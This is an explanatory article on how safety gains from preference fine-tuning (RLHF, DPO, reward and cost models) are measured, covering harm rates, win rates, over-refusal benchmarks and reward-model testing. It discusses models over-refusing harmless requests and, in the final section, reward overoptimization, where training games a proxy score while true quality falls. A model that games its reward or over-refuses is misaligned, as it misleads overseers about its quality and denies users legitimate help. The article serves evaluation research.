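# Measuring safety gains from preference fine-tuning: reward models, human raters and the choice of benchmark

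## What it means to say that fine-tuning made a model safer

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, some of it cruel or dangerous. The resulting model may continue a request for a scam email about as readily as a request for a soup recipe. Preference fine-tuning is one of the standard remedies. People, or another language model, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of response they prefer. If the judges were told to avoid harm, the model should become less harmful, and the developer usually publishes a number for how much. That number comes from comparing two models, so it depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the training.

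### Training on preferences

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual three phases. The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training the model to imitate good example responses. The SFT model then writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, labellers mark which answer in each pair they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model to those choices. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and gives back a single number $r(x,y)$, higher for responses people would prefer. The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

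$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

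In the last phase the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the scores up. The developer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started from, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The second term is a fine for drifting, and $\beta$ sets its size. It is there because the reward model learned from the SFT model's responses and is accurate only in their neighbourhood. A model that wanders far away can collect high scores for responses nobody would like, a failure known as overoptimization.

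Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. They start from a known fact about the objective above: its best solution takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Turning that around, one can read the reward off the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

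The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels as soon as this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimize directly on the comparisons. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other, and $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$. The loss is then

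$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Training makes the preferred response more likely than it was at the start and the other response less likely. It gives the most weight to the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Neither recipe includes a criterion for harm. Both train the model towards whatever the labellers preferred, and a labeller looking for the most helpful answer may well pick a dangerous one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary DPO twice from the same starting model and dataset, once on labels for helpfulness and once on labels for harmlessness. On a set of unsafe prompts, the first model gave harmless responses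 14.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. Knowing only that a model was fine-tuned on human preferences therefore gives a reader almost no information about its safety.

### Who or what scores the responses

Somebody or something has to decide whether a response is harmful, and "scorer" covers all the candidates.

A reward model can still score responses after training ends. But its zero point is arbitrary, so it can rank responses without separating safe ones from unsafe ones. To fix this, Dai and colleagues built a cost model, which is a reward model for harm. Its score rises with harmfulness, and it is trained to put the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero.

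A guard classifier is a model that only labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses one, WildGuard, to label the same response separately for refusal and harm. An LLM judge is a general language model that grades responses according to written instructions. OpenAI used such graders in its safety evaluations of GPT-5. Human raters are slow and expensive and disagree with one another, but the other scorers are meant to approximate their judgement.

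### The safety gain

Take a prompt set and a scorer, and let the harm rate of a model be the share of its responses that are harmful. What anyone actually observes is the measured harm rate, the share that the scorer flags. The safety gain is then

$$\text{gain} = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

with the same prompts and the same scorer on both sides. Dai and colleagues, for instance, put a model called Alpaca-7B through three rounds of their training, and crowdworkers labelled the responses of the model before and after. The harm rate fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, a gain of about 51 percentage points. (One could also call it a 95% reduction. Both are correct, and a reader should check which one is on offer.)

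The condition about the scorer is easy to break by accident. Kim and colleagues scored their SafeDPO model's responses to one test set twice. The share of harmless responses was about 97% when scored by a cost model and 100% when judged by GPT-4. Anyone who took the "before" figure from the cost model and the "after" figure from GPT-4 would find a gain of about three points, even though the model had not changed.

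Safety gains are commonly reported in four forms. One is the change in harm rate, and another is the change in mean score, such as the average cost or an average grade from 0 to 10. The mean reflects how far each response is from the threshold between safe and unsafe, while the rate reflects only which side it falls on, so the two can rank models differently. Kim and colleagues trained models of several sizes with SafeDPO, their variant of DPO that also uses safety labels. The 13-billion-parameter model was harmless more often than the 3-billion one (97.0% against 95.5% of the time), but its mean harmlessness score was lower (5.57 against 6.07). Which model is safer depends on whether one cares about how many responses are harmful or how harmless the responses are on average.

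The third form is the pairwise win rate. An evaluator sees the two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the safer one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator picks the fine-tuned model's response.

Elo ratings, the fourth, come from chess. They put several models on one scale, given a record of which beat which. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

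A lead of 200 Elo points makes the exponent −0.5, and $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$ is about 0.76, so the leader should win about 76% of comparisons. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, equates one unit of reward with roughly 174 Elo points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows the common convention of counting a tie as half a win for each side.

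As with rewards, only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against simply subtracting ratings from separate pools. A model rated 1,250 for harmlessness in one paper is not 50 points safer than a model rated 1,200 in another.

### A high win rate with no fall in harm

Win rates and Elo ratings measure something other than the amount of harm. The following ten prompts are invented, and so are the verdicts.

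| The prompt asks for | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| a forged doctor's note | harmless | harmless | after |
| an insult about a neighbour's religion | harmless | harmless | after |
| a scam email | harmful | harmful | after |
| a colleague's home address | harmless | harmless | after |
| a way past a school web filter | harmless | harmless | before |
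| a fake product review | harmless | harmless | after |
| a threat to send to an ex-partner | harmless | harmless | after |
| a dangerous crash diet | harmful | harmful | after |
| a false rumour about an election | harmless | harmless | before |
| a way to sell a stolen bicycle | harmless | harmless | after |

The fine-tuned model wins 80% of comparisons with the original, an Elo lead of 241 points. Its refusals may be warmer and its scam email is clumsier, but it still writes the scam email. The harm rate is 20% both before and after fine-tuning, so the safety gain is zero.

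In the real study by Dai and colleagues, human evaluators put the final model 238 Elo points ahead of Alpaca-7B on harmlessness. This is almost the same lead as in the table, and it came with a fall of 51 percentage points in the harm rate. The Elo difference alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

The win rate can also understate a safety gain. Suppose fine-tuning fixed the scam email and the crash diet and left the other eight responses unchanged. That would remove all the measured harm, but with each of the eight ties counted as half a win, the win rate would be only 60%, or about 70 Elo points.

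*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested whether preference labels from a language model could replace labels from people. It used win rates for summaries and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, many responses were equally safe and ranking them made little sense, so evaluators marked each response separately as harmless or harmful. The SFT model was harmless 64% of the time, the model that learned from human labels 76%, and the one that learned from AI labels 88%. Absolute labels seem the better default for safety, where the question is usually how often something bad happens. Win rates are useful when two models both rarely give harmful responses and a developer still wants to know which handles the requests better.

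### Over-refusal

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has a harm rate of zero, but it is useless. The harm rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a safety gain needs to be reported alongside the rate of over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Over-refusal benchmarks collect such prompts. XSTest, which several research groups use, has 250 safe prompts that look alarming and 200 unsafe ones.

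Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 openly available models. These are four of their results on a benchmark called OR-Bench, with an LLM judge as the scorer:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives unsafe content on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
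| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses two in five harmless requests, yet still produces unsafe content on more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so knowing how often a model refuses harmless requests does not help predict how often it produces unsafe content.

That correlation compares different models from different developers, so it doesn't show what happens when one developer pushes one model harder towards safety. In that case the two rates may well move together. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on XSTest, SafeDPO gave harmless responses to 100% of the unsafe prompts and refused 12.4% of the safe ones, counting partial refusals. Safe RLHF, from the same starting model, gave harmless responses to 84.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 3.2% of the safe ones. SafeDPO is clearly better on harm rate alone,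 but when refusals of safe prompts are also considered, the choice depends on what the model is for.

A low refusal rate does not prove harm either. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* keeps WildGuard's two labels separate because a response that does not refuse may change the subject or give safe advice instead of complying. Counting refusals can overstate or understate a model's safety.

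The large developers now report both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how well it handles harmful ones. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded inadequately to harmful single-message requests slightly more often than other recent Claude models.

### The choices that fix the figure

To reproduce a safety gain, a researcher needs to know five things, the first being which prompts were used to measure it. OpenAI built the main test set for GPT-5.6 around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, because an older set had become too easy to show progress. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a 5% harm rate on such a set does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

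Measured safety also depends on how responses are sampled, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Dai and colleagues' cost-model evaluation used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word and so gives one fixed response per prompt. This makes the evaluation easy to repeat, but it may miss the harmful responses of a model that produces them one time in ten. Sampling several responses per prompt catches more of them. The instructions given to the model alongside the prompt also affect the result. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai website's safety instructions than without them.

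The third choice is the scorer, which affects some figures more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two LLM judges from different model families and found that their over-refusal figures were very similar but their harmful compliance figures, which are the ones used to show a safety gain, differed substantially.

Classifying responses as harmless or harmful from a numerical score requires a threshold. Kim and colleagues counted a response as harmless if its cost was zero or less, or if GPT-4 graded it above 5 out of 10. The zero threshold comes from the cost model's training, but the GPT-4 threshold is a convention. Moving it to 7 could change the harm rate of both models being compared, possibly by different amounts.

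Finally, the size of a safety gain depends on the comparison model. In Lee and colleagues' results, the model trained on AI labels scored 24 points higher than the SFT model but 12 points higher than the model trained on human labels. Measuring the effect of preference fine-tuning requires a comparison with the model as it was immediately before that training. Product announcements seldom include this comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at avoiding needless refusals, but these are separate releases, so the improvement includes the effects of everything else OpenAI changed between them.

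## Scoring responses with a reward or cost model

A reward model can score thousands of responses in the time a crowdworker needs to read a few, and it gives the same response the same score every time. Whether its scores can measure safety depends on what the model learned in training.

### From comparisons to a score

The Bradley-Terry model starts by giving every response a positive strength. If two responses to the same prompt have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first wins with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$, so a response three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the reward $r$ stands for the logarithm of the strength, $s = e^{r}$. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

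$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The probability of all the labellers' choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Fitting maximizes this product, which is the same as minimizing the average negative logarithm of the factors, the pairwise loss:

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

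As before, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other. If the reward model scores $y_w$ two points above $y_l$, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and scoring $y_l$ two points higher adds 2.13. Two polite refusals or two sets of bomb instructions can make a valid training pair, because the loss depends on the difference between the two scores and not on whether either response is good.

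A constant added to every reward cancels out, and it can even be a different constant $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

A reward model could add five points to every response about poisons and fit the labels equally well, because the labels only compare responses to the same prompt. The same score could therefore go to the least bad of several dangerous responses to one prompt and to the worst of several harmless responses to another. The training data does not record which responses are safe, so no score can serve as a threshold for safety.

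In practice the constants aren't entirely free, because one network scores all the prompts and Dai and colleagues also add a small penalty on the square of each score, which pulls scores towards zero. But this only affects where the scores are centred, which has nothing to do with harm. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, also examined the scores of a range of public reward models and found few that centred on zero.

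If two models answer the same prompts, subtracting one mean score from the other cancels the prompt-specific term $c(x)$. An ordinary reward model can therefore support the claim that responses improved on average, at least by its labellers' standard. A harm rate also needs a threshold that means the same thing on every prompt, which such a model doesn't provide.

### The cost model's zero

To get such a threshold, Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for two kinds of judgement. The crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. They also ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. Write $s = +1$ for a harmful response and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, and let $y_w$ now be the *more harmful* response in the pair. The cost model $C$ minimizes

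$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the same pairwise loss, with harm in place of quality. The second part is a classification term that penalizes negative costs for harmful responses and positive costs for harmless ones. Adding a constant to every cost for a prompt now changes the loss, so the costs no longer include an arbitrary $c(x)$.

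Dai and colleagues point out that the classification term is itself a Bradley-Terry loss. It compares each response $y$ with a hypothetical response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. If $y$ is harmful, it should be judged more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C(x,y)-0)=\sigma(C(x,y))$ under the formula. If $y$ is harmless, $y_0$ should be judged more harmful, which has probability $\sigma(0-C(x,y))=\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Both probabilities equal $\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$, the expression in the loss. Each safety label therefore works as an extra comparison with a borderline response that nobody has to write. This also makes the costs interpretable, since a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of being more harmful than the borderline response.

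The team trained a new cost model in each of its three rounds of data collection, and then a "unified" one on a balanced mixture of all three, which it used to compare the finished models. These are the accuracies on test data:

| Cost model | Ranks a pair correctly | Separates safe from unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
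| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |
| Round 1 data, no classification term | 69.5% | 55.4% |

The last row is from an experiment in which Dai and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to the harmlessness rankings. It ranked pairs only about five points worse than the first cost model, but it was barely better than chance at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped almost completely, so a better threshold would not have helped, and the model was useless for computing a harm rate even though it ranked pairs decently.

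At 85.83% accuracy, the unified model puts about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero. Its ranking accuracy is lower, but the crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time, which may have left little room for improvement. Both accuracies were measured on responses from the same three rounds that supplied the training data. Accuracy dropped by 11 points between the first round and the second, when researchers began adding prompts written to attack the latest model. Whether or not those prompts caused the drop, it is a reason not to assume that 85.83% would hold for a different model's responses to different prompts.

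### From scores to a gain

To measure a gain, the evaluator scores both models' responses to the same prompts, then compares either the mean scores or the shares that pass a threshold. When Dai and colleagues did this with their unified cost model, the original model's responses fell almost evenly on either side of zero. After the first round of training, the responses had shifted clearly towards lower costs.

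Averages are tempting because they use all the information in the scores and move smoothly as a model improves. But they can move for the wrong reason. Here are invented costs for five prompts, where anything above zero counts as harmful:

| The prompt asks for | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| a way to stalk a former partner | 6 | 2 |
| a fake charity appeal | 3 | 1 |
| a slur disguised as a joke | 1 | 0.5 |
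| a neighbour's medical history | −2 | −6 |
| a way to cheat in an exam | −3 | −7.5 |
| **Mean cost** | **1.0** | **−2.0** |
| **Harm rate** | **60%** | **60%** |

The same three responses are harmful before and after, although the mean falls by three points and crosses zero. A careless author might report from the mean alone that the average response went from harmful to safe. More than half of the total improvement (8.5 points out of 15) comes from the last two prompts, where the model's responses were already harmless and became more emphatically so.

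The stalking advice did get less harmful, and the harm rate doesn't show it, which is a reason to report both figures. But evaluators shouldn't pick the threshold after looking at the scores, because the choice can change the result. The same ten scores in the table show no safety gain with a threshold of zero, a gain of 20 points with a threshold of 1.5 (the harm rate falls from 40% to 20%), and a gain of 40 points with a threshold of 2.5 (it falls from 40% to zero). A cost model at least has a threshold set by its training data.

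### One public reward model as the only judge

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, had no such line. He compared four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. All the training data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred responses.

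Pant tested each model on 100 prompts from the test portion of HH-RLHF, 50 from its helpfulness section and 50 from its harmlessness section. Many prompts in the harmlessness section aren't harmful, so he sampled only from those containing "kill", "murder" or "rape". Each model wrote up to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) per prompt, with no randomness, and a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored every response.

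The scores ran from about −10 to +3. After inspecting examples by hand, Pant counted a response to a harmful prompt as harmless if it scored −3 or more, and a response to an ordinary prompt as helpful if it scored above −2. The shares that passed are his Harmlessness Rate and Helpfulness Rate, and their average is his Combined Alignment Score. These are rewards rather than costs, so higher is better throughout:

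| Version | Harmlessness Rate | Mean score on harmful prompts | Helpfulness Rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | 32% |
| Supervised | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | 41% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | 55% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored higher on harmlessness than the last version, at 48% against 44%, although Pant reports in the abstract that the last version beat all the others on every metric. The last version does better on the combined score because its large lead in helpfulness outweighs its deficit in harmlessness, which is a good argument against averaging the two.

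The table also shows the effect of the preference fine-tuning itself. DPO lowered the Harmlessness Rate by six percentage points when applied to the original model and by four when applied to the supervised model. With only 50 prompts, those drops amount to three responses and two responses. The 4.76% improvement in harmlessness that Pant reports for the last version over the original comes from a single response, since 22 were harmless instead of 21.

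The means and the rates moved in opposite directions. DPO alone raised the mean slightly and lowered the rate. The last version has a higher rate than the original but the worst mean of all four. All the means lie within 0.7 points of the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could easily have changed the models' order.

A more basic problem is that the reward model gives a single score for how much people would like a response, and Pant calls this score harmlessness on one set of prompts and helpfulness on the other. He mentions that the original model often produced empty or irrelevant responses and that these tend to score very low. An empty response to a question about murder is useless but harmless. With a cut-off at −3, it may well count as harmful, which would make the original model look more dangerous than it was and exaggerate the improvement from fine-tuning.

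Pant writes that the reward model's training data included HH-RLHF, and offers this as a reason to trust it. But the same dataset was also used to train the models being scored and to supply the test prompts. He doesn't say which part of HH-RLHF the reward model was trained on, so that part may or may not have included the test prompts. Either way, a model that learned the quirks of HH-RLHF's labellers would score well with a reward model that had learned the same quirks. Those quirks include mistakes. Pant found many pairs in the harmlessness data where he could hardly tell which response was supposed to be better.

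The fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores barely moved, even though this arrangement should have favored those models. Part of the reason may be that the reward model was poor at judging harm. When Lambert and colleagues tested it on held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, it picked the response that people had preferred in 70.9% of the helpfulness pairs but only 56.4% of the harmlessness pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The jump in helpfulness that Pant reports, from 22% to 66%, probably reflects a real improvement, but his harmlessness results don't show that any of these methods made OPT-350M safer or less safe.

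### A harm scorer that had only seen attacks

A dedicated harm scorer can also fail if its training data cover too narrow a range of conversations. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early study of supervised safety tuning, which uses example responses rather than preferences. They fine-tuned several small open models on a mixture of 20,000 general instructions with responses and between 100 and 2,000 unsafe instructions with safe responses (mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5).

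Bianchi and colleagues trained their scorer on an earlier Anthropic dataset of red-teaming conversations, in which hired workers tried to get a chatbot to say something harmful. The workers rated each conversation from 0, for no harm, to 4, for strongly toxic content. The scorer was trained to predict that rating by minimizing the squared error, rather than to learn from comparisons. This avoids the arbitrary constant that comes with comparisons, because the workers' scale has a fixed zero.

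By this measure, tuning with only 100 safety examples began to reduce average harmfulness, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. But the scorer also gave high harm ratings to harmless responses, including answers to ordinary instructions and to requests for sound safety advice, such as explaining why riding a bike instead of driving reduces pollution.

Bianchi and colleagues put this down to the training data, which consisted entirely of red-teaming questions. A cooperative answer to such a question is usually harmful, so a scorer trained only on these has little opportunity to learn the difference between cooperation and harm. The team added 2,000 ordinary helpful exchanges from another dataset, rated them all 0, and trained the scorer again. The new version gave low harm scores to the harmless responses and still showed the fall in harmfulness on the unsafe instructions.

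The original finding held up, and OpenAI's moderation tool and the team's own reading of the responses supported it. But the flaw could have done real damage in a different design, because if a scorer treats helpfulness as harm, a model can improve its score by refusing more, whether or not the refusals are warranted. In this study, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples did respond with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Anyone who builds a harm scorer from red-team data should test it on ordinary, harmless conversations before relying on its average scores.

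### How researchers test reward models

For years the usual test of a reward model was to hold back some of its preference data and see how often the model agreed with the labellers. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on this test reaches only about 60% to 70% on the common datasets, because people disagree so much. They built RewardBench as an alternative. Each item has a prompt, a good response and a bad one, and people have checked the reason one is better than the other. The reward model passes an item if it scores the good response higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

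The safety section has 740 items. In 200 of them a refusal competes with dangerous or offensive text, and another 136 use questions that a model ought not to answer. The remaining 404 come from XSTest: 154 unsafe prompts, where the right choice is a refusal, and the 250 safe ones, where it is an answer. These are the results for four scorers, in per cent:

| Scorer | Prefers refusal, dangerous requests | Prefers refusal, unsafe XSTest prompts | Prefers answer, safe XSTest prompts | Whole safety section |
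|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| Dai and colleagues' first cost model | 99.0 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 81.8 |
| OpenAssistant model used by Pant | 82.0 | 76.6 | 83.2 | 75.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 | 52.9 |

ArmoRM was the best openly available reward model at the time. Zephyr is a chat model trained with DPO, and Lambert and colleagues used the DPO formula to compute rewards from its probabilities. These rewards are higher for compliance than for refusal, almost regardless of the request. The cost model has the opposite tendency and rates the refusal as better about two times in three on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

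It is reasonable for a cost model to give refusals low costs, because it measures harm and a refusal is about as harmless as a response can be. But this means that a language model that starts refusing harmless requests will tend to have a lower mean cost and so appear safer. The harm rate is less vulnerable to this, as long as the refusal and the answer it replaces both have costs below zero.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. The reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most of the prompts were typed to chatbots by real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The safety section has 450 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. GPT-4o helped judge the responses against written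 rubrics, and people checked every item.

Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as one response that doesn't comply and three that do. If that is accurate, a reward model that always favours refusals would score very well, so the 250 safe XSTest prompts in the older benchmark are still the better check for that bias.

The leading models had nearly solved the safety category in the rankings that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. All 21 scored at least 88% on safety, while the best score for following precise instructions was 66.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first overall with 84.1% and scored 96.7% on safety. General language models used as judges scored slightly lower on safety than the best specialized reward models, with 89.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

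The leading reward model's 96.7% doesn't establish that it would get a harm rate right to within a few points, because each safety item only compares responses to a single prompt. Adding any $c(x)$ to the scores therefore leaves the accuracy unchanged. Dai and colleagues' experiment without the classification term shows how much a model's ability to rank responses can differ from its ability to classify them as safe or unsafe. Testing a threshold requires checking it against individual responses to many prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe by people.

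### Does accuracy predict a safer model?

Developers mostly want reward models for training, but benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to how well a reward model will work for that purpose. When Frick and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in 2024, they tested this directly by also measuring how language models performed after training with different reward models. PPE's test items measure whether a reward model picks out correct answers and whether it agrees with people's preferences between two responses, both of which differ from recognizing harm.

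Malik and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind with their own benchmark. In the first, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model chose the best (best-of-N sampling). Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen responses (0.87, where 1 would be perfect). But the tasks covered mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions, and none of them measured safety.

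The second experiment used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave poor results. Above that level, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models with similar average performance on nine tasks. Some of the top-scoring reward models did badly, apparently because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues found the same weak relationship between benchmark score and language model quality when they tried other reward-model benchmarks.

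The advice from these experiments is to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. The experiments don't show whether a reward model with 97% safety accuracy produces a safer language model than one with 88%, because their results are averaged over general tasks. To find out, a developer has to train the language model and measure its harm rate.

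## When the evaluation score was also the training target

After preference fine-tuning, a developer can score the old and new responses with the reward model that guided the training, which takes little extra work. The new responses nearly always score higher, because the training was designed to raise that score. To learn how much of the increase reflects a real improvement, researchers track a second score that was not used in training.

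### Why the gain comes out too large

Suppose the reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality $X$ plus an error $Z$. Responses with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be the ones where the error happened to be positive. Training can't tell the two apart, so it pushes the model towards both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect for a simple case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If both also average zero, a response with a score of $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

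$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have half the variance of quality, the fraction is 2/3, so a response that scores 3 has an average quality of 2.

Scoring the starting model as well does not remove this bias. The starting model was not trained to score highly, so the errors in its scores roughly cancel out. The fine-tuned model's scores tend to be too high, which inflates the reported gain.

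In this simple case, quality still rises whenever the score does, but by less. However, training also shifts the language model's output away from the kind of text the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past what readers want, and quality can then fall while the score keeps rising.

### The gold model and its proxies

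Observing this directly would require human ratings at many points in many training runs, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the proxy and gold scores during optimization.

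They optimized in two ways: best-of-$n$ sampling, where the proxy picks the best of $n$ responses, and reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, and found that the gold score followed a simple curve in its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

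$R$ is the average gold score, with the starting model at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss.) Fitting the curve to the data gives values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that differ between the two methods and between proxies. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

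Take invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score is then $d - 0.25d^2$, and its slope, $1 - 0.5d$, reaches zero at $d = 2$. In general the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Suppose also that the proxy's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$. With $n$ rounded, the two scores develop like this:

| Responses per prompt ($n$) | KL | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
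|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses instead of 6 triples the proxy score but leaves the gold score unchanged. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would have no reason to stop at 147 responses, where the gold score peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

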